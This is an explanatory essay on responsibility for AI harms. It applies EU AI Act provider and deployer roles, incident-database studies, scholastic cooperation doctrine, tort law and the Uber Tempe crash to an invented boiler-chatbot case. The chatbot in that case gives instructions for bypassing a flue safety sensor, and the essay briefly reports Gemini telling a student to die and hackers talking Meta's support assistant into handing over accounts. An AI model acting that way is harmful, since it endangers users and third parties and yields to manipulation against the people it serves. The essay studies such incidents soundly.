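# Who answers for harm done with AI: developers, deployers and users judged by the scholastic doctrine of cooperation, by tort and product law, and by the responsibility-gap debate

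## The people behind an AI system and the ways of holding them responsible

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system harms someone, several people and organisations usually had a part in it. One company trained the system, another deployed it, and often a private person typed the request that led to the damage. Long before AI, theologians, judges and philosophers developed different ways of assigning responsibility for wrongs and accidents involving several people. Some of these depend on what a person intended, others on how much care a person took or on the condition of a product. They can lead to different conclusions about the same event, partly because they were not all meant to answer the same question.

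### A boiler company's chatbot

In an invented case, a company that sells and services gas boilers wants a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions. Training its own model would cost far too much, so it buys access to a large language model, a program trained on enormous quantities of text to produce text of its own. The company writes a page of instructions for the model, connects it to the service manuals and puts it online under the company's name. A customer writes that her boiler keeps cutting out, and the chatbot gives her steps for bypassing the sensor that shuts the boiler down when the flue is blocked. She follows them, and her lodger ends up in hospital with carbon monoxide poisoning.

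The suppliers of data and computing are furthest from the lodger. Suppose the bypass trick came from an internet forum for heating hobbyists, whose posts went into the model's training data. The forum's owner knows roughly what members write about, but had no way of knowing that a boiler company's chatbot would repeat the trick. The cloud company that rented out the chips can see how much computing its customer uses, but not normally what the finished model tells people, and its only real means of intervening is to stop supplying the customer.

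The firm that trained the model has tested it, knows that it sometimes gives wrong answers in a confident tone, and can retrain it or add filters for every customer at once. But the firm knows nothing about these particular boilers. The boiler company's engineers know what a flue sensor is for and what people ask on cold evenings. The company can forbid the chatbot to discuss safety devices, send such questions to a human, read the logs, or switch the chatbot off. But it cannot see how the model arrives at an answer, and the model may change without notice.

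The customer can read the warning sticker on the sensor and knows that somebody sleeps in the room next to the boiler, but she cannot see the instructions given to the chatbot or tell whether its answer came from a manual or a hobbyist. The lodger knew none of this and had no part in the decisions.

The firm that trained the model is usually called the developer, meaning whoever builds an AI model or system and offers it to others. The boiler company is the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority, and the customer is the user. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) contains a draft report form with fields for the model version, the system's level of autonomy, its connections to outside tools, its intended and actual use, and its known limitations. Nobody in the boiler case could fill in that form alone, because knowledge of the accident is spread among the developer,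 the deployer and the user.

### Provider and deployer in EU law

The European Union's AI Act, its general statute on AI, calls the developer a "provider". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as any person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges money. A deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", unless the use belongs to a personal, non-professional activity. Both definitions are unchanged in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, which reproduces the Act as it stood in July 2026, after an amendment that year.

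Under this exception, the boiler customer is not a deployer, and neither is a man at home who uses an image generator to humiliate a neighbour. Article 2(10) of the Act exempts such private individuals from all deployers' obligations, but ordinary criminal and civil law still applies to them.

One company can also hold two roles. Because the boiler firm put its chatbot into service under its own name, EU law would probably treat it as both provider and deployer of the chatbot, while the developer remains the provider of the model inside. The law firm Freshfields notes that under Article 25 a deployer or another third party can later count as the provider of a high-risk system.

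Article 3 also distinguishes a system's intended purpose, which the provider sets in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. A customer who acts on a support chatbot's advice is using it for its intended purpose. If someone instead coaxes the chatbot into writing threats, the question is whether the provider should have foreseen that misuse.

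### Who can be named when something goes wrong

In a real incident, an outsider often cannot tell who held which role. The largest attempt to sort this out, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), draws on 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. Its analysis is limited to the 1,901 in which a company involved had filed reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, both before and after the event. The question was whether companies had warned investors about the kind of harm that occurred. In half of these cases, the filings mentioned that kind of harm neither before nor after the event.

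A language model coded each incident from its record and the news articles behind it, and had to support every label with a quotation. A smaller model recoded a tenth of the incidents, and a human coder checked a hundred. The coders looked for a deployer, a provider and an "upstream provider", using the AI Act's definitions for the first two. An upstream provider supplied the component that failed or through which the harm came about, such as a general-purpose model inside another firm's product. The coders marked each party "named", "described" if the reports identified a specific party without naming it (such as "a US regional bank"), or "unknown" if the reports gave only a category like "scammers", or nothing. Private use had its own mark in place of a deployer, but a person who ran a scam for money counted as a deployer.

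In November 2024 a student asked Google's Gemini chatbot for homework help, and it told the student to die. Google is the provider, and the deployer is listed only as "personal use". In 2018 a machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, which put 24 workers in hospital. Amazon is the deployer, and the provider is unknown because no report identified the machine's maker.

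Who is listed as responsible can depend as much on definitions as on the facts. In April 2026 hackers talked Meta's AI support assistant into handing over Instagram accounts. Allmendinger and colleagues recorded Meta as both provider and deployer. The AI Incident Database, one of their three sources, lists the hackers as deployers alongside Meta, because its editors apply the word to anyone who "intentionally used the system". It seems to be easier to establish who made a system than who was in charge of it. The two coding models agreed more closely about providers (0.86 to 0.92) than about deployers (0.66 to 0.84), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

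The paper doesn't report how often coders could name each party overall, but it gives partial figures. Of 3,828 incidents of deliberate AI misuse, 1,706, or about 45%, have no named provider or deployer. Upstream providers rarely appear. Counting them would add only 53 incidents to the 1,901, mostly through Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. That number surely understates how often a bought component played a part, because it leaves out companies that do not file with the SEC, such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. Reporters may also not ask whose model a product uses.

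Older counts show a similar pattern. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined 962 entries in the AI Incident Database and found that the developer and deployer were the same organisation in almost 45% of them. Neither was known in 9.4%, and four fifths of those cases involved deepfakes (faked images, video or voices of real people). In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which draws on the same database, the developer is unknown in almost half of incidents. This is compatible with the 9.4% figure, because a news story may well name the police force or employer that used a system but not the firm that built it.

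Judging by their disclosures, providers also foresee risks more often than deployers do. Among the 1,901 incidents, companies had already disclosed the relevant kind of risk in 58% of cases where they had provided the system, but in only 24% where they had only deployed it. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products, which can miss risks specific to AI, including the provider's ability to change a system without telling them.

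All these counts depend on journalists. Incidents that no newspaper noticed are missing, and large companies in the English-speaking world are overrepresented. The subset of 1,901 incidents is narrower still. Deliberate misuse makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but 8% of the subset, because scammers do not file with the SEC. Richards and colleagues add that press reports rarely contain enough technical detail to show what failed. In the boiler case, a reporter could establish that the chatbot gave dangerous advice, but probably not whether the fault lay in the training data, the model or the company's page of instructions. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues used the news-based record to infer what phase autonomous-vehicle incidents had reached, as epidemiologists do with an outbreak. Their results matched the official reports that California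 requires for these vehicles little better than chance.

Better records would have to come from the companies, but they provide few. Companies' own filings reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that, in the countries it covers outside the EU, providers have no binding duty in force to report such incidents at all.

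### Blame, repair and prevention

Even when every party has been named, asking who is responsible raises three questions, one of which is who deserves blame. If a manager at the boiler company read in the logs that the chatbot was explaining how to bypass sensors, and left it running because it saved money on call-centre staff, that manager deserves blame. If nobody had read the logs, blame is harder to assign.

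Another question is who must repair the harm. The lodger has hospital bills and lost wages, and somebody may have to pay them without having behaved badly, much as an employer pays for an employee's honest mistake. The person most to blame may also be unable to pay. A further question is who must prevent the next accident, which depends mainly on who is able to. The developer might deserve no blame and owe the lodger nothing, yet still be best placed to prevent it, because one change to its model would protect the customers of every firm that uses it.

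Companies under criticism often answer a different question from the one their critics asked. Richards and colleagues describe a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that made far more errors in use than its developer had advertised. The developer's spokesperson replied that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. This bears on who could have prevented the errors, but not on whether the developer deserves blame for the figures it advertised. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing AI-made articles under invented authors, its publisher said that an outside supplier had given assurances that humans wrote them. If the publisher had good reason to trust those assurances, it is less to blame, but it would still owe readers a correction.

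Regulators mostly try to prevent harm. *The Law of Stop* (2026) lists what the AI Act requires of deployers of high-risk systems, which include software for sorting job applicants but ordinarily not a boiler firm's chatbot. Deployers must assign people to oversee the system, monitor it in use and keep its logs. After a serious incident, they must notify the provider first and then the authorities, though the paper proposes notifying both at once. These duties apply whether or not anyone has been found at fault.

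### Four ways of judging

The oldest of the four methods is the scholastic doctrine of cooperation, which Catholic moral theologians worked out from the seventeenth century onward. It concerns people who help someone else, the principal wrongdoer, to do wrong. Helpers who share the wrongdoer's bad will are engaged in formal cooperation, which is always wrong. Helpers who contribute to the act without sharing that will are engaged in material cooperation, which a serious enough reason can justify. The more distant the help, the less serious the reason needs to be. The doctrine was made for judging blame, but helpers could also use it beforehand to decide whether they might go ahead. It fits the boiler case badly, because it is unclear whose wrong act the others would be helping with.

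Negligence is the legal fault of causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. In common-law countries a claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused the damage, and that the link between breach and damage is close enough for the law to recognise, which lawyers call legal or proximate cause. The court compares the defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person or firm would have done, so good intentions are no defence. The lodger's lawyer would want to know whether the company ever tested its chatbot on questions about safety devices. The company's lawyer would point to the customer and the warning sticker. Negligence law was made to settle who must repair the harm, and the usual outcome is an order to pay money, although the court has to judge fault first.

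Product liability also provides for repair, by making manufacturers and sellers pay for the harm that a defective product causes. In many claims the victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The focus is on the product rather than the company's conduct, and the defect may be a dangerous design or the lack of a necessary warning. Part of the rationale is prevention, since the cost falls on the people who can make the product safer. In a claim over a chatbot, the lawyers first have to argue about whether software that produces words is a product.

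The responsibility-gap argument is a philosophical argument about blame. People ordinarily deserve blame for a harm only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it. An AI system that learns from data may do things that nobody programmed or expected, and then, according to the argument, there may be no person who meets those conditions. The other methods are procedures for assigning responsibility, while this is a claim that the assignment sometimes fails. A court or an insurer could still ensure that the lodger is compensated, but there would be no one whom the lodger could rightly resent or who owed an apology as the one at fault.

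## The servant who held the ladder: how scholastic moralists judged those who help a wrongdoer

In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned 65 opinions on faith and morals. One would have let a man kill a thief to save a single gold piece, and another would have let servants steal from their masters if they thought their wages too low. Proposition 51 concerns a servant whose master wants to rape a young woman. The servant lets his master climb on his shoulders to reach her window, and repeatedly carries the ladder, opens a door or gives similar help. The condemned opinion was that he does not sin mortally, that is, gravely enough to cut himself off from God, if he acts from fear of serious loss. His master might mistreat him, for example, or glare at him, or turn him out of the house. The pope condemned all 65 opinions "at least as scandalous and in practice pernicious", according to *Denzinger*,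 the standard collection of Catholic doctrinal texts.

Few people would defend this servant, but it is hard to say exactly what he did wrong. He need not want the crime, and carrying a ladder is not wrong in itself. The decree gives no reasons, and two explanations are possible. Perhaps no fear can excuse the kind of help he gave. Or perhaps fear could excuse it, but only fear of something much worse than a scowl or the loss of a job, which is how a popular article, Catholic Exchange's *Cooperation with Evil*, explains the condemnation. The difference would matter to a servant threatened with death, a case the condemned opinion does not mention. McLean Cummings followed the debate from the seventeenth century to the twentieth and concluded that nobody had resolved it, not even Alphonsus Liguori, who often gets the credit.

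### Liguori's definitions

Liguori (1696–1787) was an Italian priest who founded the Redemptorist order. His *Theologia moralis*, which began as an enlarged edition of a manual by the Jesuit Hermann Busenbaum, defines formal and material cooperation in book 2, section 63. In Kevin Flannery's translation (*Avoiding illicit connection with evil*, 2021), formal cooperation is help that "contributes to the bad will of the other and cannot be without sin". Material cooperation contributes only to the other person's bad action, and the helper does not intend that contribution.

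Liguori then allows material cooperation on three conditions. The helper's own act must be good or morally neutral, apart from the other person's wrongdoing. The helper must have a just reason for it. That reason must be weighty enough, given how grave the other person's sin is and how close the help comes to carrying it out. Official Catholic teaching still follows this pattern, as Rubio (2022) notes in *Cooperation with Evil*.

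Flannery applies the test to a hospital receptionist who keeps people out of the operating room during every procedure, abortions included, and has never thought seriously about the difference between them. (Like the other Catholic authors in this debate, Flannery takes it as settled that abortion is gravely wrong. Readers who disagree can substitute another wrong and follow the same reasoning.) The receptionist's help is material. He might have reason enough to stay if he is his family's only earner and can find no other work. If he could just as well work elsewhere, his help would still be material but would be wrong, because he is so close to the act.

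It is less clear what contributing to somebody's bad will means. Flannery translates Liguori's Latin verb, *concurrit*, as "contributes to" the bad will, while the American theologian Germain Grisez translates it as "concurs in". Concurring in a bad will sounds like agreeing with it, but a person can contribute to one while privately detesting it. The two best-known readings of Liguori differ on roughly this point.

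### Sharing the wrongdoer's intention

Grisez (1997), in *Formal and Material Cooperation in Others’ Wrongdoing*, worked out the main modern version of the view that formal cooperation means sharing the wrongdoer's intention. On this view, help is formal if and only if the helper's act and the wrongdoer's act have some bad intention in common. For Grisez, people intend what they choose to do and the ends they choose it for, but not what they merely foresee. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1961), in *War and Murder*, gives an example of the difference. Someone who goes to prison rather than do a certain thing may know that they will lose their job as a result, but no reasonable person would say that they lost it intentionally.

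Grisez imagines two police officers, George and Jane, ordered to keep anti-abortion campaigners from talking to women entering a clinic. George has invested in the clinic and wants the women to have their abortions. Jane opposes abortion and obeys only because she is afraid of losing her job. Although they do the same things, George's cooperation is formal and Jane's is material.

Grisez argues that people can cooperate formally in a wrong they dislike. His example is Christine, who manages an agency for temporary workers. A client will sign a contract only if the agency also arranges for "hostesses" who provide sexual services. Christine finds this repugnant, so she has an escort service supply the women and only passes its bills on to the client. Her cooperation is still formal because she needs the escort service to do its part to get the contract, and people intend their means as well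 as their ends. A helper also need not share the wrongdoer's whole plan. A man who tells a gang boss when inflammable goods will reach a rival's warehouse, because he enjoys watching large fires, shares her intention to burn it down even though he has no interest in her revenge.

By this standard, the frightened servant's help is probably material. He wants to keep his job, and obeying is enough for that, even if the master climbs in and finds the room empty. Similarly, if every woman turned back from the clinic of her own accord, Jane would lose nothing, but George would lose money. Christine's plan fails unless the escort service delivers. If the servant's help is material, Innocent's condemnation makes sense only as a judgement on the servant's reasons, because fear of dismissal or angry looks is far too little to justify helping with a rape.

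The servant's exact orders could change this. Grisez argues that hospital administrators who must ensure that sterilisations are done properly cannot help intending that the patients become sterile, even if they would prefer the hospital to do none. A servant ordered to make sure that the master got to the woman would be in much the same position.

### Contributing to the wrongdoer's will

Flannery doesn't believe that Liguori meant shared intention by formal cooperation. The best evidence comes a few pages after the definitions, where Liguori considers a servant who, out of grave fear, writes or carries love letters to his master's mistress. Although the servant may have no interest in the affair, Liguori calls his help formal and says it is never permissible, because it fosters the master's "obscene love". In a guide for confessors he says the same of someone who keeps watch for an assassin,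 and adds that not even the fear of death would excuse it.

To explain these verdicts, Flannery distinguishes the wrongdoer's intention from the wrongdoer's will, which is much broader. Suppose a medical student who opposes abortion hands a surgeon the instruments for one because refusing would mean failing his internship. He does not share the surgeon's aim, but the instruments lie on the tray in the order of their use, and handing them over has a point only because of what the surgeon intends. For Flannery, the surgeon's will gives the student's act its meaning, so the student's help is formal. The receptionist does the same work during any operation, so his act makes sense whether or not the surgeon is performing an abortion. Flannery's *Two Factors in the Analysis of Cooperation in Evil* (2013) had already made "segments of intelligibility" one of the two factors for distinguishing material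 from formal cooperation.

For the servant, this means that the size of the threat makes no difference. He offers his shoulders and holds the ladder only to help a particular man reach a particular window. His help is therefore formal, which is enough to explain Innocent's condemnation.

Other Catholic authors have reached a similar position by looking at what an act is for. Thomistica's *Some Simple Mistakes about Formal Cooperation* quotes a manual by the theologian Noldin, who wrote that cooperation can be implicitly formal when someone does a thing that, by its nature or in the circumstances, serves only the bad action. Such a person has the bad intention whatever they say. Anscombe ridiculed the idea that people can choose their intentions by making "a little speech" to themselves about what they mean to be doing. One of her examples was the claim that a servant may hold the ladder so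 long as he is only trying to avoid being sacked.

Anscombe's criticism applies to the servant who relies on a private declaration, but less clearly to Jane. The difference between Jane and George would show in what each of them counted as a disappointment, so it does not depend on what Jane tells herself. Anscombe also agreed that the distinction between intended and foreseen effects is essential to Christian ethics.

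*Brief of 50 Catholic Theologians and Ethicists as Amici Curiae* (Sauer, Hodes and Martinich-Sauter, 2016) takes a harder line on obedience. It was written to support religious employers who objected to a US federal rule on insurance cover for contraception. According to the brief, many Catholic theologians hold that anyone who knowingly obeys an order to further a wrong, however reluctantly, comes to share the intention behind it. The brief also describes what happened after Germany legalised early abortions in 1995 for women who could show a certificate of counselling. Some German bishops wanted Catholic counsellors to take part, expecting them to talk many women out of abortion. Pope John Paul II urged the bishops in 1998 to end the practice, because issuing the certificates involved the counsellors in carrying out the law. Issuing a certificate whose only use is to authorise an abortion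 is more like the servant's help than the receptionist's. But the brief is advocacy, and it had to show only that the employers' view was reasonable for Catholics to hold.

Liguori's own text does not settle the dispute. In his discussion of theft, he calls holding a ladder for a thief "truly indifferent" and writes that a helper does not formally join in the thief's sin unless he positively influences the thief's bad will. The Redemptorist scholar Roger Roy concluded that cooperation is formal only when it incites or encourages the wrongdoer, which would be a third reading. This reading fits the love letters, which feed a passion, better than it fits the lookout, who mainly gives safety to an assassin who has already made up his mind. Liguori does say, however, that a lookout's help at least fosters the bad will. Grisez replied to Roy that the definition contains no condition about encouragement,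 and that the remark about theft concerns joining in the thief's sin precisely as sin.

On balance, Liguori's verdicts on letters and lookouts support Flannery's position, but his remark about ladders counts against it. Charles Capps defended a strict interpretation of Liguori in 2015, and Adam Bailey replied to him in *Shared Intention and Cooperation with Evil* (2018).

### Four people and a ladder

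Liguori's test also requires a judgement about how close the help is to the wrong act. The manualists, who wrote the textbooks for Catholic seminaries until the 1960s, developed terms for this, which Grisez summarises. Immediate cooperation is part of the wrong act itself, as when a bank clerk puts the money in the robbers' bag. Mediate cooperation contributes to the act without being part of it, and is proximate or remote depending on how directly it contributes. The manualists never agreed on where to divide proximate from remote. They also disagreed about immediate cooperation. Some thought it was always formal. Many thought it could be material, but some of these held that it was still always wrong, while others allowed it when only something like money was at stake, which would excuse the clerk.

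The ladder story can be extended to four helpers: the servant, a lookout at the corner, the shopkeeper who sold the ladder and the woodcutter who felled the tree. Liguori himself judged the case of the lookout, and Flannery compares the servant's help with Liguori's examples of formal cooperation. The other entries apply the definitions to new cases.

| Helper | Closeness | If formal means sharing the intention | If formal means contributing to the will |
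|---|---|---|---|
| Servant who holds the ladder, from fear | Immediate or proximate | Material, but without a good enough reason | Formal |
| Lookout, from fear | Proximate | Material, but without a good enough reason | Formal |
| Shopkeeper who knows the plan | Proximate | Material, but without a good enough reason | Material, but without a good enough reason |
| Woodcutter | Remote | Material and permissible | Material and permissible |

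How close the servant's help is to the crime depends on how one describes it. If the crime is only the rape, he helps with a step towards it, but if it includes breaking into the house, he takes part in it as it happens. Some retellings turn the crime into a burglary, which makes the second description more natural.

The two readings differ most over the lookout. On Grisez's principles he resembles Jane, who also keeps people from interfering and acts out of fear for her job. If her cooperation is material, his seems to be too, and a bad enough threat might excuse him. For Liguori, no threat could. Flannery's approach explains why, since a lookout has nothing to watch for unless a crime is under way. It would also make Jane's cooperation look worse than it does on Grisez's principles, because her orders make sense only in relation to what happens in the clinic.

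The shopkeeper sells ladders to roofers and fruit growers. If he doesn't know what the master plans, he is not to blame. If the master tells him, his help is still material, because the sale is an ordinary one that makes sense without the crime, but the money from one ladder doesn't justify going through with it. On Flannery's reading, his help would be formal if he built a ladder to fit that one window. On Grisez's, he would have to make the crime's success part of his own plan, as in Grisez's example of someone who supplies a thief with a tool in return for a share of the proceeds.

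Catholic moralists have never thought the woodcutter must stop felling trees because he knows that some of his timber will end up as burglars' ladders. Grisez points out that grocers cooperate materially with gluttony, and letter carriers with the use of pornography. Taxpayers contribute to whatever wrongs their government commits, and are still obliged to pay. Trying to avoid all such cooperation would be practically impossible and could mean neglecting one's duty. When the help is this remote, an ordinary reason such as earning a living is enough to justify it.

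### Weighing the reason

Both readings give the same answer about helpers like the shopkeeper and the woodcutter, and in such cases the judgement depends entirely on whether the helper's reason is good enough. Grisez finds Liguori's formula inadequate here in four ways.

Liguori compares the helper's reason with the gravity of the wrong and the closeness of the help. Grisez thinks we should compare the reasons for going ahead with the reasons for refusing, which gravity and closeness only partly determine. He gives closeness no moral weight of its own. A secretary who types her employer's lies cooperates immediately in lying, and Jesus cooperated immediately in an injustice when he carried his own cross, yet Grisez condemns neither. He thinks closeness matters because it tends to accompany other things, such as the risk that the helper will be drawn in further.

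Liguori also overlooks many of the effects that helping can have. One of Grisez's examples is Pedro, who buys produce for a grocery chain from growers who mistreat their migrant workers. He considers only quality and price, and over time the workers' treatment comes to seem less important to him than it should. If some of the workers are his relatives, he may also damage his family, and if he campaigns against the growers while still buying from them, few people will take him seriously. Another example is Helen, a secretary who begins by typing letters that contain some lies. She wants to do well, so she suggests an improvement that makes one of the lies more believable, which makes her cooperation formal.

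A helper has more reason to refuse if refusal would probably prevent the wrong, a point Sauer and colleagues also stress when they discuss helpers whose contribution is indispensable. A programmer whose work assists a fraud has less reason to stay if another job is easy to find. The number of victims also matters, as does how sure the helper can be that the harm will occur.

The last gap is the hardest to fill. Liguori says that the reason must be proportionate but not how to tell whether it is. Grisez denies that anyone can tell by adding up goods and harms, because there is no common unit for, say, a family's income and a stranger's safety. He advises people instead to collect the arguments on each side, look for motives that are distorting their judgement, and imagine themselves in the place of those who will suffer. He expects that in most cases one side will then look stronger. This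 seems sensible advice for examining one's own conscience, but it is less useful for judging somebody else, since two honest shopkeepers could follow all the steps and decide differently.

Grisez accepts this limitation. His account takes the viewpoint of the person acting and leaves the outside observer's viewpoint to the law. For the same reason, he criticised the Catholic bishops of the United States, who in 1994 adopted a page of principles for hospitals that included implicit formal cooperation. Under the bishops' principles, a helper who denies sharing the wrongdoer's aim may still be cooperating formally if nothing else can explain what the helper did. Grisez objected that this infers an intention from outward behaviour, and that the page contradicts itself by treating some cooperation as both material and formal. But his method does not solve the bishops' practical problem of how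 to assess helpers who will not admit, or do not know, what they intend.

### Aquinas on who must repay

Thomas Aquinas, who wrote four centuries before Proposition 51, discussed cooperation in connection with theft rather than in a separate treatise. In the *Summa theologiae* article *Whether restitution is binding on those who have not taken*, he concludes that whoever causes an unjust taking owes restitution, even if the goods never passed through their hands. He quotes a verse that lists nine ways to cause such a taking: "By command, by counsel, by consent, by flattery, by receiving, by participation", then by silence, by not preventing and by not denouncing.

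Command, counsel, consent and flattery move the thief to act. Receiving means sheltering the thief or otherwise helping him, and participation means joining in the theft and its spoils. The remaining three are indirect and apply only to someone who "can and should prevent" the theft (*Part 2-2, Question 62*, translated by Alfred Freddoso).

Aquinas does not treat all nine alike. Five always create a duty to repay. They are command, receiving, participation, consent when the robbery could not take place without it, and failure to prevent by someone who was bound to prevent it. Advisers and flatterers owe something only if the theft probably resulted from what they said, because thieves often ignore advice. A bystander who fails to denounce a thief owes nothing unless it was part of his office to do so. Aquinas's example is rulers, whose revenues are in effect their pay for keeping justice,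 so that they must make good what people lose if robbers flourish through their neglect. (He also sets out an order in which those responsible must pay.)

In the ladder story, Aquinas's list brings in people whom Liguori's definitions leave out. A friend who praised the master's daring might share responsibility. So might a watchman who was supposed to guard the street but saw the ladder and walked on. The watchman need not share anyone's bad will, and may even hate the master, but he is responsible because he had a duty to act and the power to do so. A neighbour who saw the same thing but had no such duty would owe no restitution under Aquinas's rule, though she might be to blame for other reasons. Flannery points out that Aquinas's article is about repayment, and that a person can have a part in a wrong without owing restitution for it.

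Liguori kept the list for restitution, but some later manualists moved it into their chapters on cooperation and spoke of nine "modes of cooperation". Grisez thinks this caused confusion, because a person who commands or advises a crime leads someone else into wrong, whereas a cooperator helps with a wrong that someone else has started. Thomistica is more favourable. In the older practice, it seems, people went through the nine questions when examining their consciences and had to satisfy themselves that their help was permissible, whereas modern discussions tend to assume that help is material until somebody proves otherwise.

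### Flannery's objections

Flannery accepts most of Liguori's verdicts but, according to the summary of *Cooperation with evil* (2019), thinks the philosophy behind them "often lacks coherence". His main objection is to Liguori's idea of an indifferent act. Liguori calls it indifferent to hold a ladder or open a strongbox for a thief, since people can do such things for good or bad ends. Yet he calls it intrinsically evil to bring a prostitute small presents from one's master. Flannery replies that people can deliver presents for good or bad ends too. And if one person's wickedness cannot change the nature of another's act, as Liguori also claims, then the medical student who passes the instruments does something indifferent and cooperates only materially. Help would then be formal only if the helper shared the wrongdoer's intention, a reading Flannery rejects.

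Liguori seems to have noticed the difficulty. Later editions of his book contain an article in which he agrees with Aquinas that no voluntary act, taken with all its circumstances, is indifferent, but he did not revise the passages that depend on indifferent acts. Grisez largely avoids the problem because he asks only whether the helper's act would be wrong apart from the help it gives. But he does so by making intention the sole mark of formal cooperation, so he has to leave open the possibility that a frightened lookout is cooperating only materially.

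Flannery also complains that the injured person is neglected. Proposition 51 and its condemnation both concern the servant's soul, and the woman behind the window appears only as the object of the master's plan. Liguori's test includes the gravity of the master's sin, but not what she will suffer or what anyone owes her afterwards. Aquinas started from a theft, so he had to consider repayment from the beginning. Flannery's objection is fair to Liguori's formula but has less force against Grisez, who counts injuries to victims, and their possible resentment of helpers, among the reasons for refusing to help. Still, even Grisez is mainly asking what the helper should do, and repayment is a minor part of his account. Flannery adds that a theory built around one helper and one wrongdoer is awkward to apply to institutions.

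Another objection is that cooperation requires someone to cooperate with. Flannery's example is the Covid-19 vaccines. Pfizer and Moderna tested theirs on a cell line from a fetus aborted in the 1970s, and Johnson & Johnson used that line and another in production. Many Catholics wondered whether the companies were cooperating in abortion. Flannery argues that they could not have been, formally or materially, because they had no connection with the people who performed the abortions or created the cell lines. There might be other reasons to prefer a different vaccine, such as respect for the dead, but Flannery did not think them decisive and thought the vaccines should be strongly recommended.

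The argument depends on timing as much as on the lack of a connection. In Flannery's view, there had been a principal wrongdoer, but the act was finished decades before the companies became involved, and nobody can help with an act that is already over. Critics could answer that a company that profits from a past wrong has still done something questionable, but that may be a different kind of fault, which the distinction between formal and material help would not describe.

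If there is nothing to cooperate with once a wrong is finished, there is nothing to cooperate with in an accident like the one in the boiler case either. For such cases Flannery would return to Aquinas, who asks more generally who is responsible for an injustice and to what extent, and who allows that circumstances such as negligence can change what a person has done. The boiler company's manager, who read the logs and left the chatbot running, has something in common with Aquinas's neglectful ruler, who was paid to prevent a harm and let it happen. But Aquinas's article always involves a thief, and the boiler case has none.

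## Two car crashes: the safety driver in Tempe and the Tesla verdict in Miami

Two fatal crashes raise the same difficulty as the boiler case, because nobody involved meant any harm. In both, the person behind the wheel was looking down while a computer did some of the driving. After the crash in Tempe, Arizona, the state convicted the safety driver, and the company reached a private settlement with the victim's family. After the Florida crash, a Miami jury divided responsibility between the driver and the car's manufacturer.

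### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving software was following a test route through Tempe. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to take over if anything went wrong. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, at 39 miles per hour as she pushed a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

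The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB found that the sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, switched between the two several times, and then labelled her a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although safety drivers routinely encountered such people on the test routes.

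The software recognized that she was in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. To avoid braking hard for false alarms, the engineers had programmed it to wait one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over, but it did not signal to the driver that the wait had begun. After that second, even the hardest braking Uber allowed could not have prevented a collision. In that situation the software was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gently, not to brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

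The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but it was off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming ideal sensors. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

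Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. She told investigators she had been attending to a tablet used for logging the software's behaviour, but the tablet's data showed no such activity. The local station 12News reported that she had less than a second to react, which is roughly true counting from when she looked up. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds, probably enough to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard.

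### Uber's share, and the conviction

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. A finding of probable cause does not assign legal fault, and federal law bars claimants from using NTSB reports as evidence in suits for damages. The NTSB also listed contributing factors, including Uber's weak risk assessment, its poor supervision of safety drivers and its failure to deal with "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. More reliable automation can therefore make the person monitoring it less attentive.

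Several of Uber's decisions had made this more dangerous. In the autumn of 2017 it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In less than a year, their checks had caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez. Uber also had no safety division. The NTSB also blamed Arizona's transport department for lax oversight, and Herzberg for crossing where she did, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

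Prosecutors considered Uber first. Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had once worked with the company on a safety campaign, so it passed the decision to neighbouring Yavapai County. In a one-page letter, Yavapai County Attorney Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office gave no further reasons.

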